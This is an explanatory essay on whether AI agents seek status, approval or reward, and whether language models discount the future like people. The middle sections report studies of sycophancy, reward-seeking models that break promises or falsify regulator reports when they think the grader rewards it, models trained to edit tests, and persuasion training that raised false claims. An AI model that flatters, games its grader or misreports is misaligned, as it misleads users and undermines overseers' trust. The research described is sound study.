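A more revealing test is whether agents change what they write to win votes, since an agent that wanted esteem should repeat whatever had earned it. Li and colleagues compared successive batches of ten posts by the same agent to see whether the later batch moved closer in meaning to the earlier posts that had scored best and further from those that had scored worst. On average, it moved no more in that direction than it did when they shuffled the scores at random.

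Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) came to the opposite conclusion in *MoltNet*. They studied a month of data on 148,000 agents and reported that the agents "respond strongly to social rewards". The most popular agents wrote about 60% of their posts after their most upvoted one. In a sample of 9,214 agents, 71% wrote posts less like their stated personality after their biggest success than before it.

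Both patterns have other possible causes. An agent that keeps posting will collect more votes, so persistence could explain popularity. Agents of middling popularity wrote only about 35% of their posts after their most upvoted one, so they became less active, if anything. The personality drift could be due to time passing, because Feng and colleagues found that agents moved away from their stated interests over their first week anyway. In addition, more than half of the posts in their data were standard messages for trading a digital token, most of them from a single day in February. An agent that joined the trade would appear to change personality regardless of how many votes it had received.

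Li and colleagues' result is the better evidence about what agents write because they compared it with shuffled scores. It is weaker evidence about what agents want, because an agent that doesn't keep track of its votes can't learn from them. Even if agents did post more after a success, the cause might be a trained habit, a product to promote, or a decision by the owner.

Owners had a great deal of influence on Moltbook. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) reports that a security failure exposed the site's records, which showed that about 17,000 people were behind its claimed 1.5 million agents. People could also post directly as any agent. Ning Li used the timing of posts to separate human-led activity from the rest. The software that runs the agents wakes them at regular intervals, typically of four hours or more, so an agent left to itself should post fairly evenly. For each account,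 Ning Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. An account that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. An account with gaps of 10 minutes, 9 hours, and 20 minutes scores more than 1, which suggests that a person keeps intervening.

Of the 7,807 accounts with enough posts to measure, 36.8% looked human-led, 26.5% looked independent, and the rest fell in between. Ning Li also traced six of the episodes that made Moltbook famous. None began with a clearly independent agent, though two began with accounts that had posted too little to classify.

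A shutdown of about 44 hours happened to support the method. Owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, and accounts with irregular timing made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours after service resumed. But an unreliable server can also make an agent's timing irregular, and an agent that posts at regular intervals may still be following a personality that its owner wrote. If an agent on Moltbook boasted or chased followers, the wish for attention may well have been its owner's. That doesn't show that agents lack a desire for status, because none of these studies applied anything like the three tests.

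### Whether lacking the desire would be good

An agent with no concern for status would have no reason to undermine a colleague out of envy or hide a mistake out of pride. It could hand its work to a better system without feeling demoted. But in people, the motives behind status-seeking may also restrain bad behaviour.

Byrnes argues that Approval Reward makes people seek credit and status, but also leads them to follow norms, take pride in doing so when nobody is watching, and punish those who don't. He thinks institutions depend on this. No society can watch all its judges and police officers, and courts work because nearly all of these people want to behave honourably and will help expose the few who don't. He estimates that about 99% of people have this motive. He expects no future powerful AI agents to have it, so people would have to rely on rules that work even when everyone is looking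 for a way around them. He thinks it is unrealistic to hope to invent such rules.

Byrnes thinks ordinary rewards would not produce the same motive. Suppose an engineer secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices her robot following a rule. Byrnes expects the robot to learn to want to be noticed following rules, which gives it no reason to follow them when it is alone. Similarly, the contract-seeking translator works carefully only while its ratings matter.

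*The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have worked as reward and punishment since early in human history, and have helped to pass on norms. This process depends on people finding approval rewarding, so it would not work on an agent that was indifferent to approval.

Approval is an unreliable guide to good conduct because what earns it depends on whose approval a person wants. Byrnes says that nearly everyone can come to adopt any norm proudly, and people in a criminal gang take pride in keeping the gang's rules. One reader responded to his essay by describing how they had replaced the imagined judge of their actions with a type of fictional character they had chosen, and began to feel proud of acting for selfish benefit.

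Restraint may not need an inborn drive. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes disputes the view that people inherit mental mechanisms specialised for handling rules, and proposes a cultural explanation. Approval Reward is a broader motive than those mechanisms, so she and Byrnes could both be right. But if people learn much of their respect for norms from their culture, a model trained on that culture's writing might learn some of it too.

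Byrnes accepts that today's language models behave to some extent as though they had Approval Reward, because they imitate people who have it. He takes no position on whether this will last as the models become more capable. He is pessimistic about agents that get their abilities mainly from reinforcement learning, which he expects to lack Approval Reward unless programmers find out how to build it in.

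Moltbook provides a small example of models acting as though they cared about norms. In communities devoted to other subjects, Feng and colleagues found 886 posts about the flood of token messages, and about a third were complaints. But an agent gives up nothing by complaining, and some of the complaints may have come from annoyed owners. Agents keeping to a norm when they had something to lose by it and nobody was watching would be much better evidence.

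People who care little about approval may still seek status. In a reply to readers, Byrnes suggests that Approval Reward is very weak in a common type of sociopath, but that some sociopaths may have a strong urge to dominate. They may also seek prestige as a means to something else, much as the translator seeks good ratings. Such an agent would compete for rank whenever rank was useful, with no shame to limit how it competed.

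An agent would be safer if it cared whether people would approve of its conduct but did not care whether it ranked above anyone. That combination is possible in principle, because one agent can gain approval without another losing it. It is unclear whether developers could produce it, since Byrnes traces both concerns to the same drive in humans. A wish for approval can also lead to flattery.

An agent without human motives would also be harder to manage by the usual means. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt compares AI agents with employees and others who act on someone else's behalf. The person who delegates a task cannot see everything the agent knows or does, so the agent may neglect the task or pursue its own interests. The conventional remedies are incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt argues that these may not work on AI agents, because people cannot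 interpret the agents' decisions and because the agents act at unprecedented speed and scale.

Incentives such as pay are also limited because they rely on self-interest. A bonus influences only someone who wants money, and the threat of disgrace only someone who minds it. Kolt discusses a user who gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. Selling counterfeit goods might be the quickest way. The thought of losing a licence or facing friends and family might deter a human trader. The agent might have no such worries, and a commission would give it no reason to be honest unless money helped it towards its goal.

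Indifference to rewards has advantages too. A competitor can't win over such an agent with a job offer or a grander title, though it might still trick the agent. Developers can also retrain an agent that behaves badly, which no employer can do to an employee. But retraining only corrects faults somebody has noticed, while a person who dreads disgrace has a reason to avoid faults nobody has noticed yet. Kolt names liability as one of three principles for governing AI agents, along with inclusivity and visibility. If the law held companies liable for what their agents did, people who do care about money and reputation would have an incentive to prevent such faults.

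## Approval and reward as learned substitutes for status

Developers train language models by rewarding answers that people like. This could produce something that resembles the human wish for esteem, even though models did not evolve from ancestors who benefited from being admired. A model might learn approval-seeking, which is acting to please whoever reads its answers, or reward-seeking, which is acting to score well with whatever grades it, even when that conflicts with what users or developers want.

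### How ratings can teach a model to please

Developers usually train a second program, called the reward model, on raters' choices between a model's answers (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026, *Alignment Tampering*). The reward model scores each answer, and developers then adjust the original model so that its answers score higher.

The reward model usually assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer $A$ to answer $B$ depends only on the difference between their scores, $r_A$ and $r_B$:

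$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The last stage looks for the way of answering, $\pi$, that maximises

$$\operatorname{E}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ is the penalty for moving.

Suppose users often get a date wrong, and the model begins by agreeing with them half the time and correcting them half the time. The answers are equally good in every other way. Raters have a slight preference for agreement and choose it in 55% of comparisons. The reward model learns this perfectly, so it scores agreement higher by $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.2. The best policy then multiplies the original odds of agreeing by $e^{0.2/\beta}$:

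| Penalty for moving, $\beta$ | How often the trained model agrees |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 0.2 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 98% |

With a penalty of 1, the model agrees and corrects in the same proportions that raters prefer. With a weak penalty, it nearly always agrees, even though many raters wanted a correction. Training amplifies the preference for agreement because it favors the highest-scoring answer, even when that answer leads by only a little.

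Developers can get a similar effect without changing the model by generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. In the example, the highest-scoring of four answers agrees with the user unless all four are corrections, so the user hears agreement about 94% of the time.

Real training is messier, since answers differ in many ways and raters sometimes check facts. But a rater's choice records only which answer the rater judged better, so the reward model has to infer why. Hahm and colleagues exploited this by first training a small model to write good answers that mentioned "AI" and worse answers that didn't. When two answers were otherwise similar, the judge, GPT-4.1, chose the one without "AI" 79% of the time. Even so, training on its rankings raised the share of answers containing the word from 19% to 100%.

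Keeping the best of 16 answers raised the share less, from 20% to 60%. If the word had always decided the score, the share would have reached 97%, so other qualities still counted. Hahm and colleagues also planted nine other tendencies, including self-preservation and asking for resources, and choosing the best-scoring answers made all nine more common. The researchers had created a strong link between each tendency and good writing, and the amplification disappeared when they removed that link. Still, raters could strengthen self-preservation without asking for it if it happened to come with better answers.

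### Flattery

Flattery of users, which researchers call sycophancy, is the best-known result of this kind of training. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, within days of its release because the model had become overly flattering and agreeable. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it concluded that this and other changes had weakened the signal that limited flattery.

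Other companies' models had the same problem. Researchers led by Myra Cheng at Stanford reported later in 2025 that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, including when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. Participants in their experiments also rated the flattering answers higher in quality and were more willing to use the flattering model again. Raters with the same preference would produce the tilt in the example above, as would customers choosing between competing assistants.

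But a model that flatters does not necessarily want approval. It may have learned to agree as a habit, the way a polite person says "lovely to see you" without considering whether the listener will be pleased.

### Siding with the grader

Much of a current model's training uses automatic graders instead of human raters. A model that scores well may care about the developers' wishes or only about its score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguished these motives by changing what models believed about the grader.

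The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, generated thousands of articles, memos and other documents about a fictional situation. In one version, the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. The team trained one copy of a model on each version and gave both copies the same task. The documents described only what the grader rewarded and what the leadership wanted, so the copies had no examples of an AI to imitate.

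Both parts of the contrast are necessary because, when the researchers changed models' beliefs about only one party in earlier trials, the models inferred that the others wanted the same thing. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well either, because a model may recognise a test and choose the answer that makes it look good.

The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it later needed to finish its work.

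| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's rate was close to this 87% before it had seen any of the documents. So it was already willing to break its promise, and kept it mainly when it believed honesty would score well. A second task, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, produced the same pattern.

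Højmark and colleagues also tested preferences with no moral content, such as single or double quotation marks in code. They set the grader's preference against that of users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader's preference more in all three conflicts, though the increase was clear in some tests and uncertain in others. The versions' choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so the later ones had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

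A further check used two models that had learned to cheat. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained them on coding tasks that they could pass by editing the tests. The model based on gpt-oss-120b shifted its coding style towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The model based on Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. The documents never mentioned editing tests, which suggests that the models had learned something broader than that one method.

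This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to what it thinks a grader wants, but weaker evidence about how often this happens, because the o3 results come from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents extensively to get reliable results, and they warn that a failure to find reward-seeking in a new model could just mean that the documents didn't work. It is also possible that Olmo's training produced no such tendency.

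### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts at tasks of 10 equally common kinds. A habit that helps with only one kind can earn reward in 1,000 attempts. If the same attempts are spread evenly over 100 kinds, the habit can earn reward in only 100. Working out what the grader checks could help in all 10,000 attempts in either case. More variety therefore favors this general strategy over narrow habits, provided that what the model learns on one kind of task carries over to the others.

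Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, provides a mathematical framework for such arguments. It measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

An earlier toy model in *Physics of RL* led to a similar hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still dominate by the end if training was varied enough. The threshold was roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes, so for each tenfold drop in the starting rate, the variety had to increase by a roughly constant factor for reward-seeking to dominate.

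However, trying to do what the developers intend is also a general strategy, so varied training tasks don't by themselves favour reward-seeking over it. Reward-seeking has an advantage on tasks where the grader rewards something the developers didn't want, such as a program that passes only because the model edited the tests. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training could favour, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Developers may be able to reduce reward-seeking's advantage through "inoculation prompting", which means telling the model during training that a shortcut is allowed. A model that follows instructions can then take the shortcut and score as well as one that seeks only reward.

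### Competing for an audience

An audience choosing between two messages can prefer only one, whereas a grader can give every model full marks. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, under this kind of competition. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model produced two messages, and 20 simulated people with different personalities, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them.

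The simpler of two training methods taught the model to imitate whichever message the majority preferred. The second also taught it to predict what the audience thought of both messages. El and Zou then tested the models on new items and used GPT-4o to check for false or harmful content. The results below are for the second method. A win rate of 50% would mean that training made no difference to the model's success.

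| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained version | Messages with false claims before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, despite instructions to the models to stay truthful. One trained model called a watch case silicone when the product description did not mention the material. Another raised the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Both models also used more populist language in the campaign statements and encouraged harmful behaviour more in the social media posts.

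The paper's headline figures make the effect look larger than it was. The 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8%. For sales, the abstract pairs a 6.3-point gain from one training run with a 14% rise in misrepresentation from another. In the run with the 6.3-point gain, misrepresentation rose only 5.7%, from 2.28% of messages to 2.41%.

The table also gives some reason to doubt that winning caused all the dishonesty. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but won hardly any more often, and Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate. Some of the change may come from training a model on its own writing, regardless of which messages the audience chooses. Training another copy on randomly chosen messages would show how much.

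The gains in persuasion do seem real, at least for sales. When El and Zou showed people pairs of pitches, the participants preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. If firms train models this way because it increases sales, the models may become somewhat less truthful without anyone asking them to lie.

This training rewards a status-like aim, since one message can win only if the other loses. But the same model wrote both messages, and it had no rival to envy or reputation to build. El and Zou measured how competition changed the models' writing, and a model's writing could have changed in this way without the model wanting to win.

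### How these differ from wanting status

An agent that tutors a pupil in history might seek approval, reward or status. If the pupil got a date wrong and hated being corrected, an approval-seeking tutor would say the date was right. A reward-seeking tutor whose score depended on the pupil's exam results would correct the mistake, however annoyed the pupil became, but might also leak the exam questions. A status-seeking tutor would want to be known as the best in the school, and would mind if another tutor's pupils did better, even if this didn't affect its own pupils or its score.

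Reward, like approval, need not be positional, since every tutor in the school could get full marks. Developers can make it positional, for instance by rewarding only the tutor with the best results. A tutor that wanted only reward would then compete as hard as one that wanted rank, but it would stop caring about its rivals if the school went back to marking each tutor separately.

A model can also seek reward without wanting anyone's esteem. Bronson Schoen, one of Højmark's co-authors, agrees with the view that the grader in a model's reasoning is not a person "who claps or frowns". In coding tasks, models sometimes search for the grading program itself, and a model can tailor its code to that program without wanting anyone's respect.

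Approval-seeking is closer to the human motive because it at least concerns what a person thinks. But raters approve of answers, often without knowing anything about the model that wrote them. A model could learn to please raters without learning to seek credit, while few people who want admiration are indifferent to who gets the credit. Such a model could still mislead its users, even if it met none of the criteria for status-seeking.

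Byrnes worries about how agents trained on ordinary rewards would behave when alone, and the same worry applies to reward-seekers. Højmark and colleagues point out that without a grader, nothing ties a reward-seeker's behavior to what its developers intend. If the grader is flawed, the reward-seeker will pursue what looks correct rather than what is correct.

### Habits or aims

Both tendencies could be habits from training rather than goals. Alexander Turner, whose theorem concerned power-seeking agents, argued in 2022 that reward need not become something a model wants. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, takes up this approach and quotes Turner's example of an AI that grabs trash whenever trash appears near the centre of its view. Training may have rewarded the AI for picking up trash, but the AI doesn't have to think about reward to do it.

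To find out whether flattery is a habit or an aim, a tester could find users who enjoy being contradicted and let the model learn this from earlier conversations. Three kinds of model would then respond differently:

| What drives the model | The user is wrong | The user is right |
|---|---|---|
| A habit of agreeing | Agrees | Agrees |
| An aim of pleasing the user | Contradicts | Contradicts |
| An aim of being accurate | Contradicts | Agrees |

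The case where the user is right is more revealing, because only a model that aims to please has a reason to invent a mistake. The tester would also have to check that the model was not treating the user's taste as an instruction.

The o3 experiment already tests for reward-seeking in this way. The late version changed its behaviour after learning new facts about the grader, without having been rewarded for the new behaviour. That is hard to explain as a fixed habit of breaking promises or using a particular style of code. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic research on Claude Fable 5, in which weakening the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

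These results could still be explained by a more flexible habit, in which the model has learned to recall what graders like and do it, but only in tasks that resemble its training. Testers could check for this by offering a way to earn reward that the model has never practised, such as deliberately losing marks on one task to gain more on a later one. A model that aims for reward should sometimes find this strategy in unfamiliar settings, while a model with only the habit should usually take the immediate marks.

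Even a model that passed this test might want reward only as a means to another goal, such as avoiding retraining. Højmark and colleagues' measure does not distinguish this from wanting reward for its own sake. A tester could try to tell them apart by convincing the model that the grader will keep recording scores but that nobody will use them. A model that wants the score itself should keep working for it, but one that was only avoiding retraining has no further reason to please the grader and may change its behaviour.

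## Present bias: what it is and whether language models have it

An agent that works for reward may also care when the reward comes. People do, and their present bias leads them to abandon their plans when a reward is close. It is hard to check whether language models share this bias because it is easy to confuse with plain impatience, and most experiments on them have measured only impatience.

### Exponential and hyperbolic discounting

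Let $A$ be the size of a reward and $D$ the delay before it arrives, in days. An agent that discounts exponentially values the reward today at

$$V = A\,\delta^{D}$$

Here $\delta$ is the daily discount factor, written as $\gamma$ in the theorem about power. An agent that discounts hyperbolically values the reward at

$$V = \frac{A}{1+kD}$$

A larger $k$ means steeper discounting, and a reward delayed by $1/k$ days is worth half as much as an immediate one. Under this formula, an extra day of delay matters much more when the reward is near. If $k$ is 0.013, delaying a reward from today to tomorrow removes about 1.3% of its value, but delaying it from day 365 to day 366 removes only about 0.2%.

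A $k$ of 0.013 is close to the figure for ordinary people in a well-known questionnaire study. Someone who discounts at this rate and is offered $100 now or $120 in 30 days will take the $100, because the later $120 is worth 120/1.39, or about $86, to them now. If both payments are pushed back a year, the $100 is worth $17.40 today and the $120 is worth $19.60, so they plan to wait for the larger sum. But they will change their mind once the $100 is about 73 days away, even if they learn nothing new.

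Exponential discounting never produces such a reversal. Adding a year multiplies both values by $\delta^{365}$, so whichever was larger stays larger.

Another formula helps to separate present bias from impatience. *Temptation* (2024) credits it to the economist David Laibson. It discounts exponentially but also multiplies every reward that isn't immediate by a fixed number, $\beta$. If $\beta$ is below 1, the agent has present bias. If it is above 1, the agent has the opposite problem and keeps postponing its pleasures. The table shows what four agents think each payment is worth today:

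| How the agent discounts | $100 now | $120 in 30 days | $100 in 365 days | $120 in 395 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, $k$ = 0.013 | $100 | $86 | $17.40 | $19.60 |
| Hyperbolic, $k$ = 0.004 | $100 | $107 | $40.70 | $46.50 |
| Exponential, $\delta$ = 0.99 | $100 | $89 | $2.60 | $2.30 |
| Laibson's formula, $\beta$ = 0.8, $\delta$ = 1 | $100 | $96 | $80 | $96 |

The exponential agent is so impatient that it barely cares about next year, but it prefers the $100 in both cases and never changes its mind. The agent in the last row values next year and the year after equally, yet it plans to wait and then takes the $100 instead. Steep discounting is therefore different from present bias, and it may not be a fault if the future is uncertain enough.

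The agent with a $k$ of 0.004 waits in both cases, but it still has present bias. If the later sum were $110 instead of $120, it would take the $100 now, yet plan to wait if both payments were a year further off. With a lower $k$, the extra money for waiting has to be smaller before the agent reverses its choice.

Other people can exploit an agent that reverses its choices. A year ahead, the person with a $k$ of 0.013 would pay a small fee to exchange the $100 for the later $120. When the $100 came close, they would pay another fee to switch back, leaving them with the original $100 minus two fees.

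To detect present bias, an experimenter needs to offer one choice that includes an immediate reward and another in which both rewards are delayed. *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same* (2020) used this design with people, who chose between rewards today and in one month, and then between rewards in one month and in seven months. Without a truly immediate option, an experimenter can't accurately estimate the present-bias parameter, $\beta$.

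### Why evolution may have produced the bias

Pigeons, rats and monkeys also tend to take a small reward now over a larger one later, even when waiting would get them more food overall. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) reviews biologists' explanations. A delayed reward may never arrive, because the animal could die, a rival could take the food, or the food could rot. Early reproduction also counts for more in a growing population, since offspring born sooner make up a larger share of it.

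A constant, known risk that a reward will disappear leads to exponential discounting. If rewards disappear at a rate of $\lambda$ per day, the chance that one is still there after $t$ days is $e^{-\lambda t}$, which is the exponential formula with $\delta = e^{-\lambda}$. Such a risk can explain why animals are impatient, but not why anyone would reverse a choice.

In 1998 Peter Sozou showed that the answer changes if the animal doesn't know the risk. Suppose its beliefs about $\lambda$ follow an exponential distribution with mean $k$, so that low risks are the most likely but high ones are possible:

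$$p(\lambda)=\frac{1}{k}\,e^{-\lambda/k}$$

The chance that the reward survives is then the average of $e^{-\lambda t}$ over all the possible risks:

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\,\frac{1}{k}\,e^{-\lambda/k}\,d\lambda=\frac{1/k}{t+1/k}=\frac{1}{1+kt}$$

This is the hyperbolic formula. The curve flattens at long delays because a reward that has lasted a long time probably had a low risk of being lost all along. If the risk is known to be 0.013 a day, a reward has a 68% chance of lasting 30 days and less than a 1% chance of lasting a year. If the risk is unknown but has the same average, the chances are 72% and 17%.

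So someone facing an unknown risk would be right to take $100 now over $120 in 30 days, and also right to prefer the $120 when both payments are a year further off. But they should stick to that plan when the year is up, because if both offers still stand, the risk is probably low. By Bayes' rule, the estimate of the average risk falls from $k$ to $k/(1+kt)$ after $t$ days, here from 0.013 to about 0.0023 a day. The $120 in 30 days is then worth about $112, which is more than the $100 available immediately.

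They reverse their preference only if they ignore what they learned during the year and treat the offer as new. Animals may have evolved this shortcut because most rewards within their reach were new, such as a fruit they had just found. That is a guess, and Sozou's result by itself explains the shape of the curve better than it explains broken resolutions.

The size of the effect is also hard to explain by risk alone. With a $k$ of 0.013, a reward loses half its value in 77 days, so the risk would have to destroy half of all delayed rewards in that time. Tannira and Bettencourt report that the risk of death alone predicts discount rates between a tenth and a hundredth of those observed in people and animals. Other proposals add that an animal that waits loses time it could have spent looking for food elsewhere, and that a starving animal may not live to eat a bigger meal tomorrow.

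### An agent that may be replaced

Sozou's calculation doesn't involve genes or ancestors, so it could apply to an AI agent too. Suppose an agent runs a bakery's advertising and doesn't know when the owner will replace it. It can run a simple promotion that brings in 100 orders today, or start a campaign that will bring in 120 orders a month from now if the agent is still there to manage it. If its beliefs about the risk of replacement have the form that Sozou assumed, the agent should discount the later orders hyperbolically. An observer might call this present bias, even though the agent would have made no error.

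The agent should discount only the results that depend on its own work. If its successor would finish the campaign equally well, the bakery gets the 120 orders anyway, so the risk of replacement is no reason to prefer the quick promotion. The agent should also become more patient as the months pass and nobody replaces it.

A tester could use these points to distinguish a sensible agent from a biased one. If the owner guarantees that the agent will stay for two years, a sensible agent should start treating this month and next month alike, while an agent with present bias would keep favouring the quick promotion.

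### What the early experiments found

Developers often use a discount factor in reinforcement learning, but this training setting doesn't show how the finished model will choose. To find out, researchers have mostly asked models the same questions about money that they ask people.

In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to imagine that they were survey participants choosing between 1,000 tokens of a made-up currency in a month and a larger number later. The extra tokens amounted to interest of between 5% and 200% a year. GPT-3.5 chose the later payment 22% of the time, regardless of the interest rate. GPT-4 chose it 16% of the time, but its choices did depend on the rate. They implied that it discounted the future by roughly 170% to 220% a year, while the human studies that Goli and Singh cite all found rates below 100%. Asking GPT-4 to explain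 its reasoning first made it more patient, though still less so than people.

Goli and Singh set the earlier payment a month away to keep present bias out of the results, so their experiment is evidence only about impatience.

Goli and Singh also asked the questions in 22 languages. Both models gave more patient answers in languages such as German and Mandarin, which can describe the future without a future tense. Some researchers have reported the same pattern among human speakers. Models don't grow up in a particular culture, so if the pattern is real, they probably learned it from human writing.

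In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) gave nine models a choice between an amount of money now and $1,000 after a delay of one month to 50 years. They counted a model's answers only if it preferred some money to none and did not value a payment more when the delay was longer. Only GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro passed this test. Four of the others sometimes preferred nothing now to money later. The three that passed all discounted delayed payments more steeply than people do.

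Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing for present bias itself in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, a broader survey of 30 human biases. They gave 20 models pairs of management decisions that differed in a detail meant to trigger the bias being tested. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias, the average score for hyperbolic discounting was 0.24. Phi-3.5 scored 0.80, GPT-4o scored 0.22 and the smaller GPT-4o mini scored 0.03. A very small Llama model scored lowest, at 0.00, but it failed to choose an answer in a third of all its tests, so its score may reflect an inability to do the task rather than a lack of bias.

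Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measured the shape of models' discount curves. They offered models $1,000 now or a different sum after 1 to 60 months, and worked out what later sum each model valued the same as the $1,000. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's choices closely, while an exponential curve fitted them poorly. Among the models they analysed, larger models' choices fitted the hyperbolic curve better and the exponential curve worse.

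This is the best early evidence that models might share the human bias, but it has weaknesses. Mazeika and colleagues limited their main analysis to models whose answers formed a consistent curve. Every choice also included $1,000 now, so the study did not test whether a model would prefer to wait when both payments were distant, then switch to the earlier one once it was near. Uncertainty about whether the later money would arrive could also produce a hyperbolic curve, for the reason Sozou gave.

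Mazeika and colleagues emphasise a more favourable aspect of the result. A hyperbolic curve falls quickly at first but then levels off, so a model that follows one may still give considerable weight to the distant future.

### What newer models do

Companies have since replaced nearly all of the models in those experiments. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) tested models released between May 2024 and November 2025, and also measured each one's consistency and competence. Most of the recent models did well on both measures, and rewording the question in 36 ways hardly changed how patient they appeared.

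The results for two of these models show why the shape of the curve matters:

| Delay | Claude 4.5 Opus, discount rate | Gemini 3 Pro Preview, discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5.8% | 24.8% |
| 6 months | 5.2% | 12.4% |
| 1 year | 5.1% | 12.0% |
| 5 years | 5.8% | 9.0% |

If these are yearly rates, Claude's rate is almost the same at every delay, as exponential discounting predicts. Gemini's falls as the delay grows, as hyperbolic discounting predicts. But even Gemini discounts the future far less than people do. At 24.8% a year, it would give up $100 now for about $102 in a month, while a person with a $k$ of 0.013 would want $139.

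Claude's rate is also close to what savings can earn in a bank, so Claude may have been working out which option was the better investment rather than expressing impatience. That would be useful in a financial adviser, but we would learn little from it about how the model weighs the present against the future in other work.

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports much less orderly behaviour. For most of the models it tested, including several that reason before answering, the chance of waiting did not change with the size of the reward and the length of the delay as any sensible theory of discounting would predict. Turning reasoning on or off also changed how a model appeared to discount. Some of the worst results came from small models, such as Qwen3-4B and Olmo3-7B, which may be why the paper's findings differ so much from those of Fish and colleagues.

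Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave models the 27-question survey behind the human figure of 0.013. The models' values of $k$ ranged from 0.0016 to 0.0041, meaning they discounted delayed rewards three to eight times less steeply than humans. The highest value came from a model the researchers told to answer as a heroin user. Without that instruction, the models discounted five to eight times less steeply than humans.

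A second method gave almost the opposite result. For each of the 27 questions, Rios-Sialer and colleagues kept changing the later payment, up to 20 times the immediate one, until the model switched its answer. They could then calculate $k$ from the switching point:

| Model | $k$ from the 27 fixed questions | Median $k$ from switching points | Questions with a switching point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 0.018 | 26 of 27 |
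| Qwen3-4B, reasoning first | – | 0.037 | 10 of 27 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 0.057 | 8 of 27 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning first | – | 0.046 | 12 of 27 |

By this method, both models discount more steeply than people, if they discount at all. When Qwen3-4B reasoned before answering, it chose $31 today over $620 in a week, citing inflation as a reason. Playing a heroin user, it chose $47 today over $924 in 160 days, but chose to wait when the later amount was $925, even though its argument for taking the money now was nearly the same. In the same role, Qwen3-8B chose to wait 117 days for $54 it could have had immediately, because the delay might help with impulse control.

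A person who turned down $620 in a week for a smaller sum now would have extreme present bias. The model more likely applies a stock phrase about the benefits of ready cash, whatever the amounts are. It doesn't have a stable way of valuing time that could be biased or unbiased.

### Reasoning about deadlines

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether 30 models could take a deadline into account. The models chose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum, up to $500,000, in ten years. Some prompts said when the outcome would count. If that deadline was one, two or five years away, only the $20,000 could arrive in time, so these prompts tested reasoning rather than patience.

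Only frontier models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and the Claude models, chose correctly in 95% to 100% of these cases. Qwen3-4B chose the ten-year payment 82% of the time when the deadline was two years away. A later version, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, was right about half the time, but only because it almost always picked the option listed first.

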